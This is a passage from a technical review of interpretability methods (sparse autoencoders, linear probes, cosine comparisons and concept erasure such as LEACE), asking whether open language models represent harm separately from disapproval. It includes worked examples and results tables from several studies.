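| 20% | 0% | A plus some of B | No |
| 20% | 10% | A plus some of B | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| 10% | 20% | A minus some of B | No |

They call this mixing feature hedging. It happens because SAE training minimizes squared error, and reconstructing two concepts badly can produce less error than reconstructing one perfectly. Suppose B occurs only with A, as in the second row. Let *p* be how often A occurs alone and *q* how often both occur. If the entry points at an angle θ from A towards B, and the SAE uses the same direction to read and to rebuild the activations, the average error is

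*p* sin²θ + *q*(1 − sin 2θ)

which is smallest when tan 2θ = 2*q*/*p*. In the second row, *p* is 0.20 and *q* is 0.05, so the best angle is about 13 degrees and B gets 0.24 times as much weight as A. This agrees with the trained SAE, in which Chanin and colleagues found a ratio of about a quarter.

The sparsity penalty helps only if mixing makes the entry active more often. In the third row, B sometimes occurs without A, so an entry that includes some of B is also active on those examples. A strong enough penalty prevents this mixing. In the second row, B never occurs without A, so including some of B doesn't make the entry active on any more examples.

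Giving the SAE a second entry solved the problem in both cases Chanin and colleagues tried (the third and fourth rows). But a language model probably represents more concepts than any SAE has entries for. To see how much hedging occurs in practice, they trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, added 64 new entries to each, and continued training with and without the additions. If the old entries had contained parts of other concepts, those parts should move to the new entries. They found the most movement in SAEs with 4,096 entries or fewer, but even SAEs with 65,536 entries showed more than chance would explain. In one case, a new entry tracked the code that links a web page to its style sheet. The old entry that lost the most to it had tracked "rel", an attribute that web pages use for this and other kinds of link.

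Blending would reduce the error much more for harm and disapproval. If the two differ in 2 percent of texts and have to share one entry, the same kind of calculation gives an average error of 0.50 for an entry that tracks only harm and 0.01 for an even blend.

### When the dictionary is too large

Adding entries can create the opposite problem, called absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Chanin and colleagues describe an SAE feature that seems to track cities in the United States but is inactive on New York and Detroit, which have their own features. A text about Detroit would otherwise activate both "US city" and "Detroit", so the SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by including the general direction in the "Detroit" entry and leaving "US city" inactive.

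Absorption happens only when one concept is a special case of another, and it gets worse as the SAE gets wider. It is also hard to notice, because someone who inspects the texts that activate the "US city" feature will see only US cities and won't see the ones the feature misses.

Murder is a special case of harm, so a "murder" feature could absorb part of a "harm" feature. The "harm" feature would then be inactive on murders but active on milder harms that people condemn less. In a test with all four combinations of harm and disapproval, it could appear to track harm and respond little to disapproval, only because other features represented the most condemned cases. An SAE with a smaller dictionary would be more likely to blend harm and disapproval in one feature. A result that appears at only one dictionary size is therefore weak evidence about the model.

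One design nests small dictionaries inside larger ones to avoid absorption. The first entries have to reconstruct the activations on their own, so they can't leave gaps for later entries to fill. But those first entries then mix concepts, as a narrow SAE does. Chanin and colleagues adjusted how much the small dictionaries counted in training until the absorption and mixing roughly cancelled out. This worked almost perfectly when the specific concepts were all equally common. When they occurred in 2, 20 and 50 percent of the relevant cases, no single adjustment worked for all three.

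Checking how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations won't reveal these errors. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from thousands of known features. As correlations between features increased, most of the SAEs reconstructed the activations better, but their features became worse at detecting the true ones. This effect was modest compared with those of crowding and of hierarchies such as cities within countries. Even when activations were built from independent features, three of four SAE designs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explained 71 percent of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features.

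### When the network makes its own directions overlap

Training on correlated data can also change how the network arranges its concepts. Networks often represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The concepts' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so an active concept slightly changes the readings for others. Researchers have usually treated this interference as noise that the network has to suppress.

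Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that interference can help when concepts are correlated. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million passages from Wikipedia. A small network then had to compress each list of words into far fewer numbers (between 200 and 1,000 in the main examples) and rebuild it. Its estimate of whether word *i* is present is

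*x̂*ᵢ = ReLU(‖*w*ᵢ‖² *x*ᵢ + Σ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) *x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, *w*ᵢ is its direction, the sum runs over all the other words, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The sum is the interference. After training, words that often appear together had overlapping directions, so "December" raised the estimate for "Christmas". The names of the months formed a circle in calendar order.

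The network could hardly reconstruct the word "Beatles", for example, when it received that word alone. It did much better in real passages, because related words such as the band members' surnames supplied most of the evidence. The context improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the passages that contained "Beatles". A negative constant *b*ᵢ kept the estimate from rising too far when similar words appeared without "Beatles".

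This arrangement was more common when the network had to compress heavily or when its training penalized large weights, as the training of many language models does. With less compression, the directions became closer to perpendicular, at different rates for different groups of words.

If language models arrange harm and disapproval in this way, overlapping directions would not show that the model has merged them. The network easily distinguished the months, although none of their directions were perpendicular to one another. But a story in which cattle die and nobody minds could be a little like "Beatles" without the band. The model might normally use the neighbours' anger as part of its evidence for harm, so its harm signal would be weaker when they don't mind. A harm probe would then give the story a low score even if it were perfectly aligned with the model's harm direction. Prieto and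 colleagues studied words in a simple network, so this remains a hypothesis about language models.

### A probe that never sees its concept

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew what else the probe might have learned. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) developed a test that doesn't require this knowledge. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 everyday concepts such as horses, cars and buildings.

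For horses, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then ran it on more images without horses until it had wrongly detected a horse in 50 of them. They trained a second probe to distinguish these 50 images from other images without horses. None of its training images contained a horse, but they tested whether it could recognize one.

On average across the concepts, these "false positive" probes were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing. The two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. For comparison, the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

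Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes get much of their accuracy from things that merely accompany the concept. Some of the similarity between a concept's probe and the probe trained on its false positives may instead come from visual resemblance. Donkeys look like horses, so a good horse probe might respond to donkeys, and a second probe trained on those donkeys would respond to some horses. The synthetic images that the researchers generated to activate the car probe are better evidence for their conclusion, because they showed patches of road and vegetation. When the researchers subtracted the part of the car direction that it shared with the false positive direction, the road and vegetation became much less prominent. The ordinary probes had still learned something about the concepts themselves, because moving activations along the dog direction raised the classifier's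 scores for dog breeds about 70 percent of the time.

The same procedure would be easy to try on harm. A researcher could train a harm probe on ordinary stories, run it on harmless ones and read the ones it wrongly flags. If these are mostly about sacred ponds and broken dress codes, the probe is relying on disapproval, and if they are mostly about ugly buildings and bad weather, it is probably relying on unpleasantness. The second probe would then show how much of the original accuracy such shortcuts can explain.

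### What carries over to harm and disapproval

In stories about people's conduct, harm and disapproval are probably correlated strongly enough to cause problems for probes. The ratings of everyday dilemmas by people in Tehran, described in the last section, give a rough guide. If harm and norm violation are related only through their one shared factor, the reported loadings imply a correlation of about 0.45, and the American figures imply about 0.76. The first is just below the level at which Mueller and colleagues' probes began to degrade, and the second is well above it. The correlation could easily be higher than both in stories chosen because they have an obvious victim and an obvious culprit.

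The planted concepts also had perfect labels, because the grammar that generated each sentence determined its tense and sentiment. With harm, labellers may mislabel the exceptions that are supposed to separate it from disapproval. The lack of true labels also limits checks on SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that researchers can compute how well an SAE recovers the true features only on artificial models.

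A more basic difference is that the concepts Mueller and colleagues looked for were already separate in the models. Pythia and Gemma learned from ordinary text, in which tense and voice vary fairly freely, and the two were correlated only in the sentences used to train the probes. Harm and disapproval are correlated in the model's own training text too. If a harm probe fails on cases that separate the two, the probe may have missed a distinction that the model represents, or the model may not represent it. None of these experiments trained a language model on text in which two planted concepts almost always occurred together and then tested whether it represented them separately.

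A control experiment would help to tell which. Researchers could choose two concepts that they know the model separates, make them as strongly correlated in the training stories as harm and disapproval are, and train a probe the same way. If that probe works but the harm probe fails, the method is unlikely to be the whole problem. A good pair might be whether a character is in danger and whether the character is afraid. These usually go together but are easy to separate in a story, for example one about a man sleeping through a gas leak. Tense and voice would be too easy a comparison, because a few words in the sentence reveal them, whereas a reader often has to infer who ends up worse off.

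## What probes and features show in open language models

Several groups have trained probes for harm, moral wrongs and related kinds of badness on models with public weights. None of them varied harm and a named judge's disapproval independently. Most of their texts come from the two cells of the pond table in which harm and disapproval agree, though some studies also include harmless acts that people condemn.

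### A harm probe that works on an untrained model

Maruyama and Pace tracked harm directions through the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published snapshots (checkpoints) from throughout training. They used 39 checkpoints, starting with the model's random weights before training. To find a direction for each of seven categories, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violation, they averaged the activations over 1,000 harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless instructions. The harmful prompts mostly concern things that would hurt somebody and that most people would condemn, while the harmless instructions involve neither, so this contrast covers only the cells where harm and disapproval agree.

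In an earlier draft, Maruyama and Pace reported an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher for these directions even near the start of training. A network with random weights has no learned representation of harm, but it still turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can succeed by detecting words that are common in the harmful prompts and rare in the others.

They then had a language model reword the test prompts. At early checkpoints the AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories, but it stayed close to 1 for violence and privacy. The clearest test used datasets from Wang and colleagues, whose probes had lost between 15 and 99 percentage points of accuracy on unfamiliar data. When the harmless prompts were edits of the harmful ones that kept their structure, the untrained model scored near chance. Scores rose with training, so the model had learned something that random weights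 don't provide. When the harmless prompts were also phrased differently from the harmful ones, high scores reappeared early in training.

The arrangement of the seven directions was also partly in place before training. Drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence already formed a cluster, with privacy furthest away. Because this pattern existed before training, it is not evidence that the model learned how these kinds of harm relate to each other.

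Anyone who trains a harm probe should therefore also run it on an untrained copy of the model. Good performance there must come from the wording. Chance performance is reassuring, but the probe may still rely on single words, because a model learns what words mean during training. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) paired each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Probes trained on these pairs were right 51 percent of the time on an untrained model, which is about chance. On the trained model, they were right at least 94 percent of the time at the first layer, where the network has done little to combine words into a meaning.

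### Condemned acts with and without a victim

Yu and colleagues looked for the five concerns of moral foundations theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 versions of open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They started with one-sentence vignettes by psychologists, such as one about a girl who laughs at another student for forgetting her lines in a school play. A language model wrote more in the same style, until each foundation had a little over 200. A sixth group of vignettes, Social Norms, describes breaches of convention.

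The Care vignettes belong in the table's cell for both harm and disapproval. The Social Norms vignettes, and probably many of the Sanctity ones, involve disapproval without harm. No group was designed to cover the column in which nobody objects.

Yu and colleagues found a direction for Care by subtracting the average activation over the Social Norms vignettes from the average over the Care vignettes. This should cancel some of the disapproval, since both groups describe behavior that people object to. It probably doesn't cancel all of it, because people tend to condemn cruelty more strongly than bad manners. The Care vignettes are also longer, averaging 14.1 words to the Social Norms vignettes' 11.9. Given the spread of lengths within each group, word count alone would distinguish the two with an AUROC of about 0.8.

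Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. All five directions worked better than chance in all seven base models (models trained only to predict text). The scores were modest, though they describe the foundations as "highly separable". Authority, the most separable foundation, had a median AUROC of 0.61 across the base models, and Loyalty, the least separable, had 0.56. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the layer where each direction separated the posts best.

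Yu and colleagues conclude that separable directions support pluralist theories of morality over harm-based ones. This doesn't follow. Even if people condemn treason and sacrilege because they perceive a victim, as the harm-based account holds, a story about a traitor can differ from a story about a beating in many other ways. Burns, fractures and poisonings are all injuries, but they would almost certainly have separable directions too.

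Yu and colleagues are more cautious in the paper's appendix. Loyalty and Authority nearly coincide in all 14 models, and Fairness is closer to Authority than to Care in 12 of them. Moral foundations theory predicts a different grouping, but they note that these results do not directly test the theory and that it is unclear how the results relate to the harm-based account.

The most useful comparison in this study for separating harm from disapproval is between Care and Sanctity. People condemn violations of both, but only Care violations reliably have an obvious victim. Sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models, and Care usually was too. The models therefore distinguish, at least weakly, between text about hurting people and text about defiling things. They could do this by topic alone, since the two kinds of text tend to use different words and scenes. A researcher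 could match Care and Sanctity vignettes on how wrong people judge the acts to be, find the direction that separates the two sets, and test it on accidents, some painful and some only disgusting. If the direction still ranked the painful accidents higher, strength of disapproval would be a poor explanation for it.

### Features for suffering that is nobody's fault

Yu and colleagues also looked for SAE features in four of the models. For each foundation, they selected the ten features at each layer with directions most similar to the foundation's, then collected the web texts that activated each feature most strongly. GPT-5.1 described what the texts had in common, and people checked its descriptions and corrected about 8 percent.

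Some of the Care features are active on texts that describe harm without disapproval, the cell that the vignettes left out. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one feature is active on graphic descriptions of extreme suffering, including a passage about maggots killing pet rabbits. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a feature for natural disasters, another for medical accounts of injuries, and a third for text that condemns bullying and abuse. Floods and volcanic eruptions hurt people without a wrongdoer, so a feature that is active on descriptions of them can't be tracking only the condemnation of one.

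These examples are the best hint so far that an open model represents harm separately from blame, but the texts that activate a feature most don't show whether it also activates on a harmless act that people condemn. The disaster feature may track disasters as a topic rather than the harm they do. The features were also selected loosely, since the Care features include one for low-calorie food and one for avoiding cavities.

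A simple follow-up would be to run these features on all four versions of the leak story from the section on test sets.

### What six moral probes have in common

Reblitz-Richardson studied how probes for different moral concerns relate to one another in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. The six probes covered the usual five moral foundations plus liberty, and each was trained on 32 pairs of moral and neutral sentences. In most Care pairs, the moral sentence involves both harm and disapproval and the neutral one involves neither. In pairs for foundations such as Sanctity, the moral sentence probably involves disapproval without harm. The sentences were not labeled separately for harm and disapproval.

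The average cosine over all pairs of the six moral probes was 0.26. It should be close to 1 if the model had only a single signal for "this is about morality", and close to 0 if the six concerns had nothing in common. Six probes built in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic had an average cosine of 0.013. The moral probes therefore share a component that this mixture of other concepts lacks.

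That component could be predicted disapproval, because all six kinds of moral sentence concern conduct that people judge. A supporter of the harm-based account could just as easily say that it is harm. It could also be emotional intensity. Reblitz-Richardson raised the last possibility and described a suitable control, pairing emotional but non-moral sentences with neutral ones, but did not run it.

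The six directions showed no sign of forming the two groups that moral foundations theory predicts (care, fairness and liberty in one, loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other). The test was too weak to rule those groups out, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the smallest possible *p*-value was 0.10. Care and sanctity clustered together most often, in 10 of the 16 layers.

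Reblitz-Richardson attributes this pairing to the statistics of the training text, in which people may write about protecting the vulnerable and protecting the sacred in similar ways. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure the training text. If it is right, directions for harm and disapproval would probably overlap too, because writers often mention them together. Such an overlap wouldn't mean that the model confuses harm with disapproval, as the example of the months in the last section showed.

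### What the cosine between two probes shows

The cosine similarity between the directions of a harm probe and a disapproval probe depends partly on the texts used to train them. A value near 1 is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has merged the two concepts, nor is a value near 0 enough to conclude that it represents them separately.

Suppose a model keeps harm and disapproval completely separate, on perpendicular directions *h* and *d* of length one. A researcher uses the 10,000 invented texts from the section on correlated data, where the two differ in 2 percent of cases, and finds each direction by subtracting averages. On average, the harmful texts contain *h* + 0.98*d* and the harmless ones contain 0.02*d*, so the "harm" direction is *h* + 0.96*d*. By the same calculation, the "disapproval" direction is 0.96*h* + *d*. The cosine between them is

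(0.96 + 0.96) / (1 + 0.96²) ≈ 0.999

Suppose one model represents harm and predicted disapproval in orthogonal directions, and another has a single blended direction. If the two concepts almost always occur together in the training texts, the cosine between the harm and disapproval probes would be close to 1 for the first model and exactly 1 for the second, a difference no real experiment could detect. With 250 stories for each of the four combinations of harm and disapproval, the first model would give 0 and the second would still give 1. A high cosine is therefore informative only if the training texts separate the two concepts.

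A low cosine can be just as misleading. Imagine a model that represents disapproval and many topics but has no general harm concept. A "harm" probe trained on violent scenes would learn disapproval plus violence as a topic, while a "disapproval" probe trained on breaches of etiquette would learn disapproval plus table manners. If *s* is the part they share, and the topic parts are perpendicular to it and to each other and have the same length as some vector *t*, the cosine is

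‖*s*‖² / (‖*s*‖² + ‖*t*‖²)

When the topic parts are twice as long as the shared part, the cosine between the two directions is only 0.2, so they look quite distinct even though the model represents nothing about who is worse off.

The neutral texts matter for the same reason. If several probes share them, any peculiarity of those texts becomes part of *s*. Reblitz-Richardson showed this with a shared set of 40 neutral statements, and also built directions from the psychologists' original vignettes. The last three rows of this table are from a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, and use differences between averages instead of trained probes.

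| Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Six non-moral concepts, each with its own matched neutral sentences | 0.01 |
| Six moral foundations, each with its own matched neutral sentences | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences | 0.53 |
| Six different foundations within Reblitz-Richardson's dataset | 0.41 |
| Six different foundations within the psychologists' vignettes | 0.62 |
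| The same foundation in the two datasets | 0.07 to 0.21 |

The directions for six unrelated concepts had a higher average cosine than those for the six moral foundations, only because the unrelated concepts shared their neutral sentences. In the larger model, the directions for care and authority from one dataset could easily be more alike than the directions for care from two different datasets. Noise explains part of this, since the vignettes supplied only five sentences per foundation.

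The shared neutral texts cast doubt on one result about harm. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, from racial hate to employment scams, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95 percent of the probes' combined squared length. If the probes were about equally long and equally similar to one another, the average cosine similarity between pairs of them must have been about 0.95.

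This similarity may not reflect one general harm concept. All 55 probes used the same ten harmless prompts for comparison, and each had only ten harmful prompts of its own. Unrelated concepts with a shared comparison set reached a cosine similarity of 0.53, so part of the similarity probably comes from the design. The rest could reflect harm, disapproval or the phrasing of the harmful prompts. The words that most activated the probe for data theft included "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". Shah and colleagues' texts come only from the cells where harm and disapproval agree, so even a real single direction could represent harm, disapproval or a blend of the two.

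Cosines are also a poor guide to how well a probe works. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that further training rotated the direction for harmful requests by as much as 35 degrees, a cosine of 0.82, but the original probe still worked about as well as before. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), the most accurate probes were not the ones with the greatest geometric separation.

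### Perpendicular probes with matching scores

Two probes can be perpendicular and still give nearly the same scores. The covariance between the scores of probes *w*₁ and *w*₂ is *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose the first and second entries of the activation vector always rise and fall by the same amount. If one probe uses only the first entry and the other uses only the second, the probes have a cosine of 0, but their scores have a correlation of 1.

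Reward models learn to predict which answers people will rate highly, so they come closer than most systems to predicting approval explicitly. ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, gives each answer 19 scores, with names such as safety, honesty and helpfulness, and combines them into one. The weight vectors behind these scores are nearly perpendicular, but the safety and honesty scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 over 1,600 answers from a dataset of human preferences.

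This correlation doesn't prove that ArmoRM confuses safety with honesty, because safer answers may usually be more honest too. A stricter comparison used 200 pairs of answers that people had rated as similar in correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but with one clearly more helpful than the other. The safety score was higher for the more helpful answer in 71 percent of pairs, and the helpfulness score was higher for it in 67 percent. People hadn't rated the safety of these answers, so the more helpful ones may have been safer as well.

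ArmoRM's safety score agreed with people's choices in 52 percent of ordinary preference pairs, which is close to chance, but in 87 percent of pairs about refusing dangerous requests and 95 percent of pairs about refusing offensive ones. The texts are answers to users' messages and aren't labeled for who ends up worse off, so they can't be assigned to the four cells. But the results show why a probe named "harm" should be judged by its scores on stories that vary only harm, not by its name or its angle to other probes.

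If a model has separable directions for several kinds of wrongdoing, it has more than one signal for "bad" and keeps information about what kind of bad thing a text describes. But when harm and disapproval always occur together in the test texts, the same directions could come from a harm concept, predicted disapproval or a blend of the two.

### Studies that vary two properties independently

A few studies have separated harm or morality from some other property. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes a direction that responds to harm aimed at the model itself, such as insults and denials that it is a person. To check that the direction didn't just detect nasty words, it included messages in which users aimed much the same insults at themselves. Average scores for the different kinds of insult ranged from 0.25 to 0.70 when users insulted the model and from −0.15 to 0.19 when they insulted themselves,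 and the drop appeared in at least 22 of 25 models.

This is good evidence that the direction depends on the target as well as the wording. It doesn't separate harm from disapproval, because changing the target changes both. Insulting oneself can be harmful, as insulting someone else can, but it probably draws less disapproval.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compares a direction for harmful requests with the change in activations that accompanies a refusal, in a model that handles English and several Indian languages. The two directions were almost perpendicular at every layer, with cosines no larger than 0.10. The harm signal was clearest in the middle layers, and the refusal signal grew much larger towards the end. Refusal is the model's own behaviour, though, and a model could refuse a request without predicting that anyone would condemn it. The requests again come from cases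 where harm and expected disapproval agree.

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) has the most thorough crossed design. It uses 68 sentences in which moral value and grammatical correctness vary independently. For example, some describe donating a kidney to a stranger and others selling counterfeit cancer medicine, with anywhere from no errors to several. Another 68 sentences mention an object, such as a watch, whose price has nothing to do with the act. The wrongs are mostly both harmful and condemned, and the good acts are neither, so these sentences don't separate harm from disapproval either.

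People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. In some models, moral value leaked into the other ratings.

| Model | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Price ratings and real prices | Price ratings and human moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
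| Gemma-2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.41 | −0.04 |

On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of one about paying for clean water in poor villages at 9.29. Moral content affected the models' ratings of grammar and price, but their moral ratings barely depended on either. Cho and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the prices in these sentences, so it is unclear whether people would also value a watch less if a criminal wore it.

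In the three open models, they then computed a moral direction by subtracting the average activations for terrible acts from those for admirable ones, and edited the activations to remove or reverse the part along it. The models' moral ratings got worse, as expected, but their grammar and price ratings improved. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. The moral information had been interfering with the other judgments, which a high cosine or a correlation between ratings could not have established.

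The base versions of all three models also had correlated projections for morality and the other two properties, so training on instructions and feedback can't be the whole explanation. A single shared direction for "good" doesn't fully explain the pattern either. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the moral and price projections was −0.80, so the same objects appeared more valuable next to worse acts. The leak may mostly affect older or smaller models, since GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are no longer current, kept grammar and morality about as separate as people do.

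The same design would work for harm and disapproval. A researcher could ask a model how badly off the campers are in each version of the leak story and, separately, how strongly the owners condemn Dana, then measure whether either answer changes when only the other should. Cho and colleagues' moral direction would be the wrong one to remove afterwards, because removing it would suppress both. It came from contrasts between actions that differ in both harm and disapproval, such as smuggling clean water into a war zone and setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami.

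## Concept erasure tests and their limits

Erasure seems to offer a direct test of whether a model has merged harm and disapproval. A researcher erases disapproval from the activations, then trains a new probe for harm and asks the model whether anyone in the story is worse off. The researcher then repeats the test with the roles reversed, erasing harm and looking for disapproval. The obvious way to read the first half is this:

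| After erasing disapproval | The model still answers questions about harm correctly | The model's answers about harm get worse |
|---|---|---|
| **A new probe can still read harm** | The model stores harm separately and uses it | The model stores harm separately but answers partly from disapproval |
| **A new probe can't read harm** | The model gets harm from somewhere the eraser didn't reach | The model has one blended concept |

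*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring how much a model uses a property by removing it and seeing how the model's behavior changes. In BERT, an early Google language model, how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on it.

The bottom right interpretation is the least reliable, because a model that stores harm and disapproval completely separately can produce the same result on ordinary stories.

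### How the erasers work

*Null It Out* (2020) describes the older method, null-space projection. The researcher trains a linear probe for the concept and subtracts from every activation its component along the probe's direction *w*. That probe now gives every text the same score. A second probe trained on the edited activations can often still do better than chance, because several directions carry part of the concept. So the researcher repeats both steps, sometimes dozens of times.

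Repeated projection is mostly unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed gender from word representations in a single step, by projecting out the difference between the two groups' averages. This blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of the older method and changed the remaining space less.

This follows from a theorem in *LEACE*, which states that no linear probe can predict a concept better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. A linear probe's average score for condemned texts equals its score for the average activation of those texts. For any convex loss (the usual kind in training probes), the probe therefore can do no better than if each text's activation were replaced by its group's average. If the groups have the same average, the probe would then give every text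 the same score, which is no better than a constant guess. Equal group averages are equivalent to zero covariance between the concept label and every entry of the activation vector.

Many edits meet this condition. LEACE is the one that moves the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average activation, and *W* is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. *P* keeps only the part along the direction that covaries with the concept, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept and activations with an invertible covariance matrix Σ, this simplifies to

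*r*(*x*) = *x* − *c* · [*c*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)] / [*c*ᵀΣ⁻¹*c*]

where *c* lists the covariance of each activation entry with the label.

LEACE's whitening matters when two concepts have overlapping directions. Suppose the harm and disapproval directions have a cosine of 0.9, and the stories are balanced so that the two concepts are uncorrelated. Subtracting everything along the disapproval direction would shrink the harm signal to 0.44 of its length. Without noise, LEACE would leave the harm signal intact. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the simpler subtraction is the same as LEACE if the activations have zero mean and equal, uncorrelated variation in every direction. Real activations usually don't meet these conditions, which is another reason for caution about edits like the one Cho and colleagues made along their moral direction.

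### A separate harm concept that seems to disappear

Suppose a model stores harm in one coordinate, *h*, and disapproval in another, *d*, each +1 when present and −1 when absent. The two coordinates differ in 2 percent of texts, as in the invented example from the section on correlated data, so their correlation is 0.96.

The covariances of the two coordinates with disapproval are 0.96 and 1, so *c* = (0.96, 1). The formula then maps (*h*, *d*) to (*h* − 0.96*d*, 0).

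| | Share of texts | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, condemned | 49% | (1, 1) | (0.04, 0) |
| Harm, accepted | 1% | (1, −1) | (1.96, 0) |
| No harm, condemned | 1% | (−1, 1) | (−1.96, 0) |
| No harm, accepted | 49% | (−1, −1) | (−0.04, 0) |

The eraser has worked as intended, since the average for condemned texts is now (49 × 0.04 − 1.96) / 50, which is zero, and the average for the others is also zero. But the coordinate that represented only harm is now close to zero in 98 percent of texts, and its correlation with harm has fallen from 1 to 0.28.

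Without noise, a probe could still recover harm from the sign of the remaining number, but a little noise prevents this. If each coordinate starts with independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, a probe identifies harm correctly almost every time before the erasure and only about 55 percent of the time afterwards. The researcher would probably conclude that the model had one blended concept. Reversing the roles wouldn't expose the mistake, because erasing harm leaves *d* − 0.96*h*, and disapproval then seems to vanish in the same way.

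Anyone who knows whether a text is harmful can still tell from the remaining number whether people condemn the act. Among harmful texts, that number is 0.04 if they do and 1.96 if they don't.

The next table compares this model with one that stores only the blend (*h* + *d*)/2. Each figure is the share of the variation in harm that the best linear probe explains, without noise.

| Model | Stories | Before erasing disapproval | After erasing disapproval |
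|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coordinates | Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Blend | Ordinary | 0.98 | 0 |
| Separate coordinates | Balanced | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blend | Balanced | 0.50 | 0 |

It is hard to distinguish 0.08 from 0 on ordinary stories, but the two models differ greatly on stories balanced across the four cells.

Measures of how concepts interact can have the same problem. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) score the interference between two concepts by erasing one with LEACE and measuring how much of the other's readability is lost. They can do this in both orders and average the results. The separate coordinates would get an interference score of 0.92 in each order on ordinary stories and 0 on balanced ones. Researchers can still use the score to anticipate damage from erasure. Pont and Garth used it to disentangle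 concepts before applying existing erasers, which raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by about 22 points on average and left about as much of the erased concept as the erasers did alone.

### When the eraser relies on a probe

Another weakness of null-space projection is that it removes whatever its probe has learned. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can learn the wrong features even when the right ones would give it perfect accuracy.

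The proof is about max-margin probes. When several boundaries classify every training text correctly, a max-margin probe uses the one farthest from the nearest texts. Under some conditions, ordinary logistic regression also approaches this boundary if trained long enough.

In a small example of this failure, harm is still +1 or −1, but disapproval varies in strength. Mild cases follow the usual pattern, with a disapproval of 0.2 for harmful acts and −0.2 for harmless ones. The exceptions are all extreme, with a disapproval of 2 for harmless acts and −2 for harmful ones. A clean disapproval probe, which uses only the disapproval coordinate, would classify every case correctly, but the mild cases would lie only 0.2 from its boundary.

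Giving some weight to harm moves the mild cases farther from the boundary. It also moves the exceptions closer, but they start far enough away to allow this. The best compromise gives harm a weight of 0.67 and disapproval 0.74, which puts the nearest texts 0.82 from the boundary. The probe is 100 percent accurate with or without weight on harm, so we can't tell from its accuracy that nearly half of its weight is on harm.

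Projecting out this probe's direction damages the harm coordinate by making it depend on disapproval, which it did not before. The harm value of a harmful act with a disapproval of 2 falls from 1 to −0.44, so a part of the model that reads harm from that coordinate would treat the act as harmless. For a harmful act with a disapproval of −2, the value rises from 1 to 1.55.

The result depends on which texts lie closest to the boundary. If some of the mild cases were exceptions, tilting the probe would bring them closer to the boundary, and the clean probe would do better. A researcher could therefore improve the probe by including mildly condemned acts that hurt nobody and mildly accepted acts that hurt somebody, as well as the dramatic cases writers tend to think of first.

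Kumar and colleagues also tested how repeated projection affects real classifiers. In one task, the classifier had to detect whether a sentence contradicts the one before it, and the concept to remove was the presence of negation words such as "nobody", which are more common in contradictions. They trained each classifier only on examples with the same value of the unwanted concept, so that the classifier would not learn to rely on that concept. Removing the concept should then have made no difference.

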